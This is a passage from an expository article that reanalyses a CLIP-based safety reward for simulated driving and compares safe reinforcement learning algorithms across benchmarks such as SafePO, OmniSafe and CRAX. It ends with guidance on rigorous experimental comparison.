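The improvement now appeared on Hard instead of Medium. The June explanation was that the method worked on Medium and failed on Hard because of the visibility of merging cars, which can't account for the opposite pattern.

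On Medium, the new method's catastrophe rate was about the same in June (26%) and September (28%). Its advantage over PPO-Lagrangian disappeared because the baseline's rate fell from 41% to 26%. The baseline's rate also fell on Easy, from 30% to 14%, which accounts for most of the new method's apparent harm there. The two evaluations used different trained policies, numbers of episodes and handling of traffic, so the cause of these changes is unclear.

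The result on Hard is the strongest in the three papers. The new method had the lower catastrophe rate on nine of the ten seeds, and a t-test on the published rates gives p ≈ 0.03. But September's main comparison also included Easy, Medium and Bullet, a task from Bullet-Safety-Gym on which the rates were 13.2% and 12.7%. If the method had no effect on any of the four tasks, four independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time.

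On Easy, PPO-Lagrangian did better on all three seeds. Tetteh and Fleming called this an important adverse result and did not identify its cause. With only three seeds per method, an exact test cannot give a one-sided p below 0.05, however large the difference.

When tested on Hard, both methods far exceeded the training cost limit of 25, with average costs of 149.8 for PPO-Lagrangian and 105.1 for the new method. The new method showed no improvement at the end of training, when the average costs were 40.9 and 43.8 respectively. During training, the policies chose actions partly at random and drove in random traffic, whereas in testing they always took their most probable action in fixed traffic. The new method's advantage on Hard may therefore depend on how the policy is run.

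The settings also limit the conclusion. Traffic density rises from 0.1 to 0.35 between Easy and Hard, and the map grows from three blocks to seven, so a reader can't tell whether the method needs dense traffic, long routes or neither.

### The same experiment, run twice

Tetteh and Fleming also repeated their experiment by accident. They had trained a second set of policies, with five seeds per level, to test a different setting of the confidence weight, but the software never applied that setting on MetaDrive. The second set therefore had the same configuration as the first.

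| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian | New method, first set | New method, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | 25.2% |
| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | 21.2% |
| Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% | 27.6% |

The two sets differ by 7.5, 6.8 and 8.2 points. The second set alone would have shown an improvement of 4 points on Hard instead of 12, and a fall of almost 5 points on Medium instead of a rise of 2. Combining all 15 runs on Hard gives a rate of 22.1%, 9.5 points below PPO-Lagrangian. Tetteh and Fleming concluded that they could detect the direction of the change on Hard but could not estimate its size precisely.

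Results were similar with two other sets of captions, one of them as general as "the car is driving safely". Their catastrophe rates on Hard were 22.2% and 20.4%, again with ten seeds. On Easy, both were worse than PPO-Lagrangian, at 26.0% and 23.3%. The direction of the effect therefore doesn't depend on one choice of words. But these comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same PPO-Lagrangian runs. If those ten runs on Hard were unusually bad, every version of the method would look better than it is.

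Four seeds on Hard appeared in both sets, but their combined catastrophe rates differed by 11.5 points. A seed fixes the random numbers, but the hardware can still affect the result. In October, Tetteh and Fleming replayed stored FormulaOne runs on several groups of machines. All five replays on the original group matched exactly, and none of the seven on other groups did. Processors can round numbers slightly differently, and over 1,000 steps a tiny difference can change a car's path. The September training runs used a cluster with several models of graphics processor, which may be why identical seeds produced different policies, but neither paper tested this.

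Differences between machines can prevent a single run from being reproduced exactly, but averages over many seeds still hold because those differences become part of the variation between runs. The October study of individual video frames needed replays that matched the original runs, so Tetteh and Fleming checked the replays and rejected any that didn't match.

### Low cost from cars that barely move

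A car that doesn't move has few collisions. On MetaDrive Hard, Tetteh and Fleming counted the episodes with no cost and a return below 20, which suggests that the car made little progress. These episodes made up 28.6% of the total with the new method and 5.2% with PPO-Lagrangian, and most came from two training seeds.

None of these episodes can be a catastrophe, so they lower the rate. Leaving them out gives 19.4/71.4 = 27.2% for the new method and 31.6/94.8 = 33.3% for PPO-Lagrangian, which shrinks the gap from 12 percentage points to 6. This adjustment is rough, because the cars may have stood still in episodes that were unusually easy or unusually dangerous, but it suggests that inactivity could explain about half of the improvement.

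The problem was worse on FormulaOne. The track has seven stages, and no car completed any of them in 1,000 test episodes from 20 runs. Unconstrained PPO drove the furthest, with an average path of 5.7 distance units and a cost of 342. The new method averaged 2.3 units at a cost of 15.7. Across six methods, average cost and distance had a correlation of 0.98. Distance doesn't fully explain the differences in cost, since four of the methods drove between 1.9 and 2.3 units at costs ranging from 15.7 to 38.9. Still, a low cost is poor evidence of safe driving when no car completed a stage.

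In FormulaOne, whether the new method looks safer also depends on the choice of baseline. The new method had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%, compared with 18.3% for one version of PPO-Lagrangian (three seeds) and 2.5% for another (two seeds). The second version was the closer match because it made 40 passes over each batch of experience, as the new method did, while the first made 10. Tetteh and Fleming concluded that the comparison provides no useful evidence about safety.

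### Return that came from the bonus

A return of 31.8 was possible even if no car could complete the first stage, because the training software included the CLIP bonus in the recorded reward. For a version of the method without the confidence weight, the safe score was about 0.636 at every step, so 1,000 steps added 0.1 × 0.636 × 1,000 = 63.6 points, wherever the car went. The recorded return was 63.9, so the race itself contributed about 0.2 points.

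In nine such runs, Tetteh and Fleming estimated that the bonus made up between 99.1% and 99.8% of the recorded return. The full method recorded a return of 31.8 in training but earned 0.06 when tested without the bonus. Unconstrained PPO earned 0.63 in the same test. There was already a sign of this in the June paper's test results, which gave an average return of 0.07 for the method and 0.10 for PPO-Lagrangian.

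Three of the June conclusions depended on this number: that the CLIP reward was the main cause of better performance, that the method combined progress with low cost, and that separate safe and danger scores worked much better than an older approach that normalises them together. With the algorithm CPO, separate scores raised the recorded return from 21.6 to 63.9, and every seed with separate scores beat every seed with the older approach. The statistical test correctly found a difference in recorded return, but that return included the bonus, which is larger with separate scores. Once Tetteh and Fleming subtracted the bonus, the two versions differed by less than 0.1.

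The cost figures survive, because the bonus never entered the cost. So do the MetaDrive catastrophe rates, which depend only on cost.

### No early warning

The June paper's central idea was that the danger score would raise λ before collisions accumulated. In September, Tetteh and Fleming measured this effect. On FormulaOne, the danger score averaged 0.624, so the extra term in step 6 was 0.01 × (0.624 − 0.5) = 0.00124. The ordinary term, J_C − d, had a median size of 15.2. Over 8,572 training rounds in 189 runs, the extra term never reversed the sign of a non-zero J_C − d. When they recalculated the updates without it, λ changed by at most 0.00036.

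A larger weight would not have solved the problem, because averaging the score over a whole round of training loses the timing of any warning. As shown earlier, this can leave a change in the cost limit as the score's only effect.

They then tested whether the score predicted collisions at individual steps. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen step shortly before a collision has a higher score than one that no collision soon follows, so 0.5 means no information. They calculated 96 AUCs for CLIP's scores on FormulaOne, looking up to 40 steps ahead. All were between 0.149 and 0.497, so even the danger score tended to be lower before a collision.

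A score that reliably falls could still be useful, so in October, Tetteh and Fleming examined what made it fall. They applied CLIP to recordings of three policies that had never used it, which included 130 separate collisions. About 20 steps before contact, the confidence weight dropped. The drop was 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was far away and 0.34, which was compatible with zero, when it was near. If CLIP were detecting hazards, the drop should have been largest near one.

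Before contact, the score for the safe captions fell by 0.53 standard deviations. It fell almost as much, by 0.51, when the captions were negated ("the racecar is not centered on the track and is not driving safely"). Scores for captions about unrelated scenes, such as a bowl of fruit, rose. CLIP seems to have been measuring how closely the picture resembled a racing car on a track, whatever the caption said about safety. A car that has drifted off line looks less like that scene and may also be about to crash.

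On MetaDrive Hard, where the safety improvement appeared, Tetteh and Fleming did not find even this indirect signal. The confidence weight showed no reliable change before any of 416 collisions.

### A constant in place of the confidence weight

The confidence weight might still have helped in some other way. To test this, Tetteh and Fleming compared four versions on MetaDrive Hard with identical settings and 200 test episodes per seed. In one version, they fixed κ at 0.85, its average in earlier runs. In another, they copied κ's values from a different episode, so they varied realistically but were unrelated to the current picture.

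| Confidence weight κ | Seeds | Catastrophe rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (PPO-Lagrangian without CLIP) | 10 | 28.1% | 142.2 |
| Calculated from the current picture | 10 | 19.2% | 102.6 |
| Fixed at 0.85 | 15 | 17.6% | 90.9 |
| Copied from another episode | 15 | 21.0% | 109.9 |

The main comparison, chosen before the experiment, was between the fixed weight and no CLIP, which differed by 10.6 points (p = 0.036). The experiment was designed to detect differences of 13.3 points or more. When the true effect is smaller than that, significant results tend to be those that came out too large by chance, so 10.6 may be too high. No other comparison remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The October experiment therefore doesn't establish that the original method beats PPO-Lagrangian.

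The fixed and calculated weights differed by 1.6 points (p = 0.71). Tetteh and Fleming noted that this doesn't prove they are equally good. If the figure of 13.3 points assumes the usual 80% power, the uncertainty is wide enough that the calculated weight could be anywhere from about 8 points better than the fixed one to 11 points worse.

The constant's success isn't surprising, because the median weight was already between 0.90 and 0.98 in a sample of pictures from Hard in the September paper. The bonus also still included CLIP's safe score, though that score may have been nearly constant too. On FormulaOne, the standard deviation of the danger score was only 1% of its average. If the safe score varied as little on MetaDrive, the car received about 0.1 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 0.05 points per step, whatever was in the picture.

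A fixed bonus per step can still change behaviour if the car can make the episode last longer. Crashes did not end episodes in these experiments, but reaching the destination normally does in MetaDrive. The bonus would then slightly reward a car for arriving late or not at all, which would fit the inactive episodes on Hard. This explanation is untested, because none of the four versions gave PPO-Lagrangian 0.05 points per step without CLIP.

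## Which findings survive a change of benchmark

When Tetteh and Fleming repeated their own experiment, the improvement disappeared in one traffic setting and appeared in another. Switching to a new benchmark changes far more than repeating an experiment does, because the physics, the obstacles, the code and usually the research team are different. An advantage that reappears on a new benchmark is therefore unlikely to come from one team's reward or settings.

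Researchers can use the same algorithm to train a new policy on another benchmark, which tests whether the training method works more widely, or run an already trained policy there unchanged, which tests whether the policy's behaviour does. The robot results below all come from policies trained, or trained further, on the benchmark used to score them.

### One running task in two simulators

The closest match between two suites is Ant Velocity, a task in which a four-legged robot earns reward for running forwards and incurs a cost whenever it exceeds 2.62 metres per second. Tomilin and colleagues compared their PPO-Lagrangian in CRAX with OmniSafe's in Safety-Gymnasium, training each version for 2 million steps with ten seeds. To put the returns on the same scale, they switched off CRAX's reward scaling and fixed its episodes at 1,000 steps. Both versions reached a return of about 3,000 with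 a cost around the limit of 25, but CRAX's reached these levels in about half as many steps, and its cost overshot the limit by less.

Several differences remained that could affect the speed of learning and the overshoot:

- Contact physics. The robot runs by pushing against the ground, and the two physics engines calculate contact forces differently. The same action can therefore produce a slightly different speed. Near the threshold this matters, because 2.61 m/s costs nothing and 2.63 m/s costs as much as any higher speed.
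- Action clipping. Only OmniSafe's version can incur a penalty for actions outside the allowed range, and that penalty grows with the square of the action. If the range ends at 1, a sampled action of 3 incurs nine times the penalty of an action of 1, although the motor applies the same force. This is why its return started so much lower.
- Network defaults. CRAX's policy network has four layers of 32 units, and the networks that estimate future reward and cost have five layers of 256. OmniSafe's version has different network sizes and optimiser settings.

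Tomilin and colleagues didn't vary these one at a time, so nobody knows which of them made learning almost twice as fast in CRAX.

The matching returns are only somewhat reassuring, because the speed limit largely determines how much return a robot can get without breaking it. On the same task after 10 million steps, OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a page of benchmark results, lists returns between 3,042 and 3,262 for CPO, FOCOPS, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. Unconstrained PPO had a return of 5,978 and a safety cost of 958. Since four different algorithms got such similar returns, it is not surprising that one algorithm got similar returns in two simulators. The test also covered only PPO-Lagrangian, so it can't show whether a ranking of algorithms would carry over from one simulator to the other.

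### Point Goal and Car Goal

The navigation tasks are a harder test, because the algorithms' results differ more. Four suites or libraries have results for a task called Point Goal, all with a cost limit of 25, but the set-ups are not the same:

- Safety Gym used the original robots, 10 million steps, three seeds and policy networks with two layers of 256 units.
- Safety-Gymnasium adjusted Point and Car to shake less. Its algorithm library, SafePO, used two layers of 64 units for these robots.
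- OmniSafe ran the Safety-Gymnasium tasks for 10 million steps. Its published script uses five seeds.
- CRAX rebuilt Point Goal with more goals and denser hazards in a walled arena. It used 500 million steps and ten seeds, and its hazards cost more towards the centre.

Ray and colleagues published their Safety Gym results for individual tasks only as curves, but Ji and colleagues also ran OpenAI's 2019 code and reported the numbers. The tables give the return as a percentage of unconstrained PPO's, with the cost in brackets.

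| Point Goal, level 1 | OpenAI's code | SafePO | OmniSafe | CRAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 81% (50) | 78% (27) | 80% (29) | not tested |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 65% (24) | 72% (23) | 73% (23) | not tested |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 66% (19) | 47% (38) | 51% (26) | 94% (25) |
| PID-Lagrangian | not tested | 31% (26) | 33% (26) | 93% (25) |
| FOCOPS | not tested | 56% (33) | 59% (34) | 102% (25) |
| P3O | not tested | not tested | 6% (31) | 92% (25) |

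| Car Goal, level 1 | OpenAI's code | SafePO | OmniSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 94% (62) | 78% (41) | 76% (43) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 72% (26) | 82% (27) | 81% (27) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 52% (13) | 43% (10) | 40% (22) |
| PID-Lagrangian | not tested | 3% (62) | 32% (31) |
| FOCOPS | not tested | 52% (23) | 46% (32) |
| P3O | not tested | not tested | −3% (51) |

The comparison between CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian holds up best. CPO exceeded the limit on both tasks with all three programs, at costs from 27 to 62, while TRPO-Lagrangian's costs stayed between 23 and 27. CPO earned more reward on Point Goal, but on Car Goal it did so only with OpenAI's code.

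SafePO and OmniSafe shouldn't count as two independent confirmations, because the same team at Peking University built both. Many of their numbers are nearly identical. On Humanoid Velocity, for example, both report a cost of about 60 for TRPO-Lagrangian, while most other algorithms are within the limit. OmniSafe's standard deviation is 117, so a few bad runs or episodes probably produced that average. The two libraries would be very unlikely to get the same average this way unless they share code or even data.

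PPO-Lagrangian's results on Point Goal are less consistent. The algorithm is safe with OpenAI's code, well over the cost limit in SafePO, and just over it in OmniSafe, where the cost was 25.8 with a standard deviation of 35. With that much spread, chance could explain much of the difference.

FOCOPS had higher returns than PPO-Lagrangian in SafePO, OmniSafe and CRAX, although in CRAX a better clip setting removed that lead on Point Goal. Its measured safety depends on the implementation. On Car Goal, the original FOCOPS program had 79% of PPO's return at a cost of 61, far over the limit, while SafePO's version had 52% at a cost of 23, which is within the limit.

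P3O's results change most between benchmarks. In CRAX, it was close to the other constrained methods on Point Goal at level 1, and at level 3 it had the highest return of the methods that stayed within the limit. In OmniSafe's results, it exceeded the limit on all eight navigation tasks, and its return was never above 1.6. The shorter training, the different tasks and the different code could each explain the difference.

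Even OmniSafe's pages are inconsistent about P3O. The *Case Study* describes it as relatively conservative, with lower costs and lower rewards, but that analysis covers four tasks and excludes data points more than three standard deviations from the mean. P3O's cost on Point Goal averaged 31 with a standard deviation of 80, which suggests that a few episodes with very high costs raised the average. Excluding such episodes could make an algorithm like this look cautious.

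### Whether Lagrangian methods keep to the limit

Ray and colleagues concluded in 2019 that Lagrangian methods enforce the limit more or less reliably and that CPO doesn't. Counts from the two later sets of tables give mixed support for this conclusion. Each cell shows how many tasks an algorithm finished with a cost of 25 or less.

| | SafePO, navigation | SafePO, speed limits | OmniSafe, navigation | OmniSafe, speed limits |
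|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25 of 40 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 19 of 40 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 6 |
| CPO | 15 of 40 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 6 |

The Lagrangian methods still do better than CPO on navigation. Across SafePO's 40 navigation tasks, the average excess over the limit of 25 is about 6 for PPO-Lagrangian, 9 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 14 for CPO. But a method that exceeds the limit on 15 of the 40 tasks is hard to call reliable. On the running tasks with a speed limit, CPO does best of the three.

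The 2019 result even reverses on some of the original tasks. Safety Gym had six constrained environments for the Point robot, and SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in all six. Safety Gym's own formula for normalised violation gives:

| Six Point environments | Safety Gym, 2019 | SafePO, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| CPO | 0.35 | 0.12 |

Ji and colleagues ran OpenAI's PPO-Lagrangian code on four navigation tasks, and it stayed within the limit on all of them. SafePO's version exceeded the limit on two of the four. Both use the same Lagrangian idea, so SafePO's code or settings are a more likely explanation than the method itself.

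Some of the passes also mean very little. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on all eight tasks with Doggo, the four-legged robot, but earned less than a tenth of PPO's return on six of them. This repeats a finding from 2019, when the Lagrangian methods were safe with Doggo largely because they achieved almost nothing.

Another group of methods in OmniSafe stays within the cost limit by ending the episode once the accumulated cost reaches it. On Car Button at level 1, the PPO version had a higher return than TRPO-Lagrangian (4.5 against −0.4) and a lower cost (25.00 against 38). The PPO version's cost had a standard deviation of zero because every test episode reached the limit and stopped there. A robot that had to keep going would accumulate more cost. Ji and colleagues explain in a footnote to the OmniSafe paper that the stopping rule produces these figures.

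GUARD partly supports the 2019 ranking. Zhao and colleagues compared three families of methods on four tasks chosen to represent simple and complex robots. Lagrangian-based methods were the safest, followed by CPO and related methods, and then by methods that correct each action with a separate safety layer. The CPO family kept returns closest to those of unconstrained TRPO but sacrificed safety, particularly with complex robots. Both observations match Safety Gym's.

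The same paper states that safety layers can reduce cost better than CPO or Lagrangian methods. Both statements may be right for different robots. On the robot arms, the safety layers did well on return and safety, while the Lagrangian methods struggled to learn the task. GUARD can't show whether Lagrangian methods reliably meet a cost limit, because its target cost was zero and the methods rarely reached it.

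The GUARD conclusion that safe algorithms are resilient to harder constraints also needs care, because the score divides each algorithm's cost by TRPO's. When Zhao and colleagues replaced fixed hazards with "ghosts" that chase the robot, most algorithms' normalised cost fell, but TRPO's own cost rose. If an algorithm's cost rose from 5 to 9 while TRPO's rose from 10 to 30, its score would improve from 0.5 to 0.3 even though its robot had become less safe.

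CRAX gives the strongest evidence that Lagrangian methods are reliable. PPO-Lagrangian finished within the cost limit on 23 of 24 combinations of task and difficulty level. The one exception was Point Circle at level 1, where its cost was 25.3.

Measurement noise may explain part of the contrast with SafePO. If the test is noisy, an algorithm that settles at a cost of exactly 25, the limit, will measure above it about half the time. If single-episode costs have a standard deviation of 35, like PPO-Lagrangian's on Point Goal in OmniSafe, the average of ten episodes has a standard error of 11. CRAX averages 128 episodes for each of ten policies, which reduces the standard error to about 1 if differences between policies are ignored. CRAX also trained for 50 times as many steps as OmniSafe, which gave the multiplier λ far longer to settle.

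The claim that PID control makes Lagrangian training steadier is better supported than the claim that it improves the final policy. Ji and colleagues found that PID-Lagrangian spent less of its training in the range they labelled "strongly unsafe", and training violations with PID control were also smaller in CRAX. But SafePO's PID-Lagrangian finished Car Goal at a cost of 62, compared with 10 for the ordinary version.

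### CRAX's ranking over 24 task levels

CRAX has eight tasks with three levels each. The algorithm with the highest return among those with a cost below 25 wins. Because so many costs are just above 25, the last two columns show the number of wins with a cut-off of 27. The policies were trained with a limit of 25 in both cases.

| Algorithm | Wins | Task levels within 25 | Wins with a cut-off of 27 | Task levels within 27 |
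|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 17 | 7 | 21 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 20 | 6 | 23 |
| CRPO | 3 | 14 | 5 | 21 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 23 | 1 | 24 |
| PPO (unconstrained) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 1 | 19 | 1 | 24 |
| Sauté | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| PPOCost (fixed penalty) | 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 |

P3O and FOCOPS have the most wins under either cut-off, so that result doesn't depend on tenths of a point, but the safety ranking does. At a cut-off of 27, PPO-Lagrangian's lead over PID-Lagrangian disappears, and CRPO goes from 14 passes to 21. Sauté, PPOCost and PPO still have large failures.

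The number of wins doesn't show how much an algorithm won by. P3O won Spider Lift at level 3 with a return of 0.1, while unconstrained PPO earned 15.6. None of the algorithms that met the limit there had learned to walk usefully. PPO-Lagrangian, by contrast, has few wins despite its excellent safety record. On Point Goal at level 3, both it and P3O stayed within the limit, but PPO-Lagrangian's return was 7.0 and P3O's was 56.0.

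All six of FOCOPS's wins were on navigation or robot-arm tasks. FOCOPS often learned almost nothing on tasks that require a robot to walk. The table compares its level 1 return with PPO-Lagrangian's.

| CRAX task, level 1 | FOCOPS | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 37.2 | 34.3 |
| Point Push | 64.3 | 26.6 |
| Reacher Reach | 149.4 | 100.2 |
| Point Circle | 88.7 | 89.9 |
| Humanoid Height | 2,564 | 2,793 |
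| Humanoid Velocity | 228 | 2,443 |
| Walker Pathway | 877 | 8,974 |
| Spider Lift | 0.4 | 15.5 |

From CRAX alone, a reader might conclude that FOCOPS is unsuitable for walking robots. Safety-Gymnasium points the other way. Its speed-limit tasks also use walking and running robots, and FOCOPS did about as well as PPO-Lagrangian on most of them:

| Safety-Gymnasium task (SafePO) | FOCOPS | PPO-Lagrangian |
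|---|---|---|
| Ant Velocity | 3,291 | 3,222 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 6,503 | 6,587 |
| Walker Velocity | 3,116 | 2,757 |

Both methods met the limit on all three. On Humanoid Velocity, FOCOPS earned 9% of PPO-Lagrangian's return in CRAX and 99% in Safety-Gymnasium. The two versions of the task have different episode lengths, so their raw returns aren't comparable, but if FOCOPS couldn't control a humanoid, it would have done poorly in both.

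CRAX's settings could plausibly explain the difference. Tomilin and colleagues tested hyperparameters on Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach, none of which involves walking. The weight that keeps FOCOPS's policy close to its previous version was 1.5 in both suites, so that setting alone can't explain the difference. Nobody has yet tested the other settings on CRAX's walking tasks.

### New observations and new starting points

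An algorithm can also lose its advantage when only the robot's input changes. By default, the policy in CRAX receives numerical readings from simulated sensors. Tomilin and colleagues retrained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS on 64-by-64-pixel images from a camera either mounted on the robot or filming it from outside.

On Point Goal, Point Push and Point Circle, all four methods got lower reward from the robot's own camera than from its sensors, and lower still from the outside camera. With images, the constrained methods no longer stayed reliably within the safety limit. On the other five tasks, none of the methods learned a useful policy from images, not even PPO, which ignores the limit. Results from sensor readings are therefore weak evidence about a system that has to work from a camera.

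Tomilin and colleagues also tested whether a policy learned in one setting helps in another. In one experiment, they trained each algorithm on levels 1, 2 and 3 in order, keeping the network weights and splitting the usual number of steps equally among the levels. In another, they trained PPO on level 3 without a constraint for half of the steps, then continued training from its weights with a safe algorithm for the rest.

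| Level 3 task | Easier levels first | Unconstrained PPO first |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | no improvement | no improvement |
| Reacher Reach | higher return for all except PID-Lagrangian | all except FOCOPS exceeded the limit |
| Walker Pathway | improvement | improvement |
| Humanoid Height | improvement | no improvement |

On Walker Pathway, direct training made the policies so cautious that they left much of the cost allowance unused, while a policy that could already walk well used more of it. On Reacher Reach, half the training budget was not enough for most algorithms to correct the unsafe behavior they had inherited. Both experiments allowed further training on the new level, so they don't show how a policy trained on level 1 would behave on level 3 without it.

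### Retrained methods and transferred policies in driving

Running a driving policy unchanged in another simulator is difficult because the inputs and controls differ. A highway-env policy receives a table of 25 numbers and picks one of five manoeuvres. The MetaDrive policies of Tetteh and Fleming received 259 numbers and set the steering and acceleration directly. Running either in the other's simulator would require software to translate the observations and actions, and mistakes in that translation could themselves cause crashes.

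CaRL's strong results in CARLA and nuPlan came from separate policies, one trained in each simulator. These results are evidence about the training method, but they don't show whether the policy trained in CARLA could handle nuPlan's recorded city traffic.

Within one simulator, a policy's inputs keep the same format, so it can be tested on new roads without retraining. Suppose policy A crashes in 4% of its training scenarios and policy B in 6%, but on unseen roads A crashes in 15% and B in 8%. A would look safer if they were compared only on familiar roads, even though B crashes less on new ones. We can't tell from Tetteh and Fleming's MetaDrive results whether such a reversal occurs, because all of their test scenarios belonged to the training pool.

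New traffic conditions can also reverse a ranking. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, forced lane changes reversed the order of the Lagrangian method and the rule-based expert. Moving to real vehicles or robots is an even larger change. Ji and colleagues caution that results from Safety-Gymnasium may not carry over to complex real-world applications, and left tests on physical robots to future work.

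## What a rigorous comparison requires

A research team can rule out many of these reversals by settling a few things before training. Each step below prevents a particular error.

1. State the claim and the one comparison that will decide it. A team that trains first can later pick the task, limit or measure on which its method happened to do best.
2. Fix the environment's version, reward, cost, cost limit and episode length, and publish them. Otherwise an easier task can look like a better method. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adds the scenario files, the code version and any rescaling of the observations.
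3. Include four kinds of baseline. An unconstrained algorithm shows whether the limit binds. A fixed penalty shows whether adjusting the penalty helps, and a Lagrangian method shows whether the new idea beats the standard one. In driving, a rule-based driver shows whether the task needs learning at all.
4. Give every method the same number of tuning trials and the same training budget, in steps or in computing time. This keeps effort from passing for merit.
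5. Train, tune and test on separate scenarios, and retrain with new seeds after tuning. Otherwise the test partly rewards memory and luck.
6. Report return, cost, task progress and violations during training in separate columns. A car that hardly moves can have an excellent cost. *Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise proposed separate measures for training and testing, because each can reveal problems that the other misses.
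7. Calculate intervals from the differences between trained policies, since thousands of episodes from three policies say little about the fourth.
8. Repeat the comparison in a second environment, to find out whether the result depends on the first.

### Choosing the settings

The new seeds in step 5 matter because the best settings can depend strongly on the seeds used for tuning (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023, *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*). If a team tries 20 settings with three seeds each, the best score will partly reflect lucky seeds.

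The team also needs a rule for choosing each baseline's settings. Choosing by return alone will favour settings that break the limit. Bista gives an example rule that subtracts 10 points of return for each unit of cost above the limit, with smaller deductions for frequent violations and slow decisions. Under the main deduction alone, a policy with a return of 80 and a cost of 26 scores 70 at a limit of 25, so it loses to a policy with a return of 75 and a cost of 25. But on a task where returns run into the thousands, a deduction of 10 points hardly matters, and the rule would choose unsafe settings. A fixed penalty in training has the same weakness. A simpler rule is to choose, from the settings that meet the limit on the tuning scenarios, the one with the highest return.

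### Faults that raise no error

Faulty code can produce believable results. Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026), in *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, audited a benchmark in which five algorithms assign electric cars to charging stations in two simulated Moroccan cities. They found five faults, none of which stopped the simulation. One inflated the count of rejected cars by a factor of up to 125, because the code applied a penalty at every time step instead of once per rejection. Another rescaled a distance twice, which shrank that part of the reward to about a ten-thousandth of its intended size.

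A third fault affects any study that pairs runs by seed. A single random number generator supplied both the breakdowns at charging stations and the algorithms' own random choices. One algorithm drew up to 64 numbers per learning step and the random baseline drew one, so they soon faced different breakdowns under the same seed. A driving simulator with this fault would give two methods different traffic in what looks like the same scenario.

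Pairing is worth protecting because it can make a comparison much more precise. In an invented example by Bista, two algorithms' scores on five shared seeds differ by 0.022 on average. The standard error of that difference is 0.013 if we treat the ten scores as unrelated, which is too large to rule out chance, but 0.004 if we use the five paired differences.

Moumni and colleagues also retested an earlier comparison of two reward settings, using seven pairs of runs and 24 tests. No difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but with only seven pairs, none could have. Seven pairs allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/128, or 0.016. With 24 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/24, or 0.002, which requires at least ten pairs. Moumni and colleagues rightly treat the result as insufficient evidence, not as evidence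 of no effect. A team can avoid most of this problem by naming one main comparison in advance.

Missing episodes can distort a result too. *Rollout Cards* (2026) audited 50 popular code repositories for running and scoring AI agents, and none showed failed or skipped attempts beside the main score. Differences in scoring rules alone changed success rates by up to 24.6 percentage points. Suppose a car collides in 5 of 100 episodes and the simulator fails in another 10. The collision rate is 5% of all episodes, 5.6% of completed ones, or 15% if all 10 failed episodes also involved collisions.

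### A worked comparison

Suppose a team has two driving algorithms, A and B, and wants to know whether B is safer. The first environment is a merging road with one-kilometre routes. An episode ends at the first crash, which has a cost of 1, so the average cost is the share of routes with a crash. The reward is one point per ten metres driven, minus 0.2 points per second.

The team chooses the crash rate at a limit of 5% as the main comparison in advance, and also trains at limits of 2% and 10%. The baselines are PPO, PPO with three fixed penalty weights, PPO-Lagrangian and a rule-based driver. The team tunes each learning method over 20 settings with three seeds each, then trains every final configuration with ten new seeds. All final policies drive the same 500 held-out routes. The table shows the crash rate, followed by the return.

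| Method | 2% limit | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.3%, 58 | 5.2%, 74 | 10.1%, 82 |
| A | 2.1%, 66 | 4.8%, 80 | 9.7%, 85 |
| B | 1.6%, 71 | 3.1%, 77 | 5.9%, 79 |

At the 5% limit, B crashes on 1.7 percentage points fewer routes than A. The standard deviation between policies is 1.5 points for A and 1.2 for B, which gives a 95% interval of 0.4 to 3.0 points for the difference. So B has the lower crash rate, but A has the higher return.

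B is also slower, averaging 9.3 metres per second to A's 11.4, and it uses only part of its allowance, so it may just be a more cautious version of A. A plot of return against crash rate, with straight lines joining each method's three points, can help settle this. A method can achieve any point on one of its lines by choosing at random, with the right probabilities, between the policies at the line's two ends.

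A's line starts low on the left, climbs steeply and then flattens. B's starts higher and is flatter throughout. They cross at a crash rate of about 4.4%, above which A is the better choice. At B's crash rate of 3.1%, A's line is at a return of about 71, compared with 77 for B. To check this, the team retrains A with a limit of 3% and gets a crash rate of 3.0% and a return of 72. An equally cautious A earns less than B, so extra caution doesn't explain B's result.

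PPO with a fixed penalty has crash rates of 3.9%, 7.0% and 11%, with returns of 66, 76 and 83. These points lie almost on PPO-Lagrangian's line, so adjusting the penalty helped to hit a chosen limit but did not improve the trade-off. The rule-based driver crashes on 1.4% of routes with a return of 72, about the same as B at the strictest limit. Someone who needs a crash rate that low has no clear reason to use either new algorithm. Unconstrained PPO crashes on 14% of routes, which confirms that all three limits bind.

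A crashed about 1,900 times while learning at the 5% limit, compared with 3,100 times for B. The difference would matter if the training took place on a real road.

The second environment has city junctions. At the 5% limit, A crashes on 5.1% of routes and B on 4.6%, with standard deviations of 1.9 and 2.1 points. B's true rate could be anywhere from 2.4 points lower than A's to 1.4 points higher. The team can therefore claim that B crashes less than A on the merging road at a 5% limit and has the better trade-off there at crash rates between about 2% and 4%, but not that B is safer in general.

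Papers differ in how much of such a plot they provide. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which trains policies from recorded data, used limits of 10, 20 and 40 on MetaDrive, though with only three seeds. Milosevic and colleagues used five seeds on their eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks but only one limit, 25, so their results can't show whether two methods' lines would cross.

### What it costs

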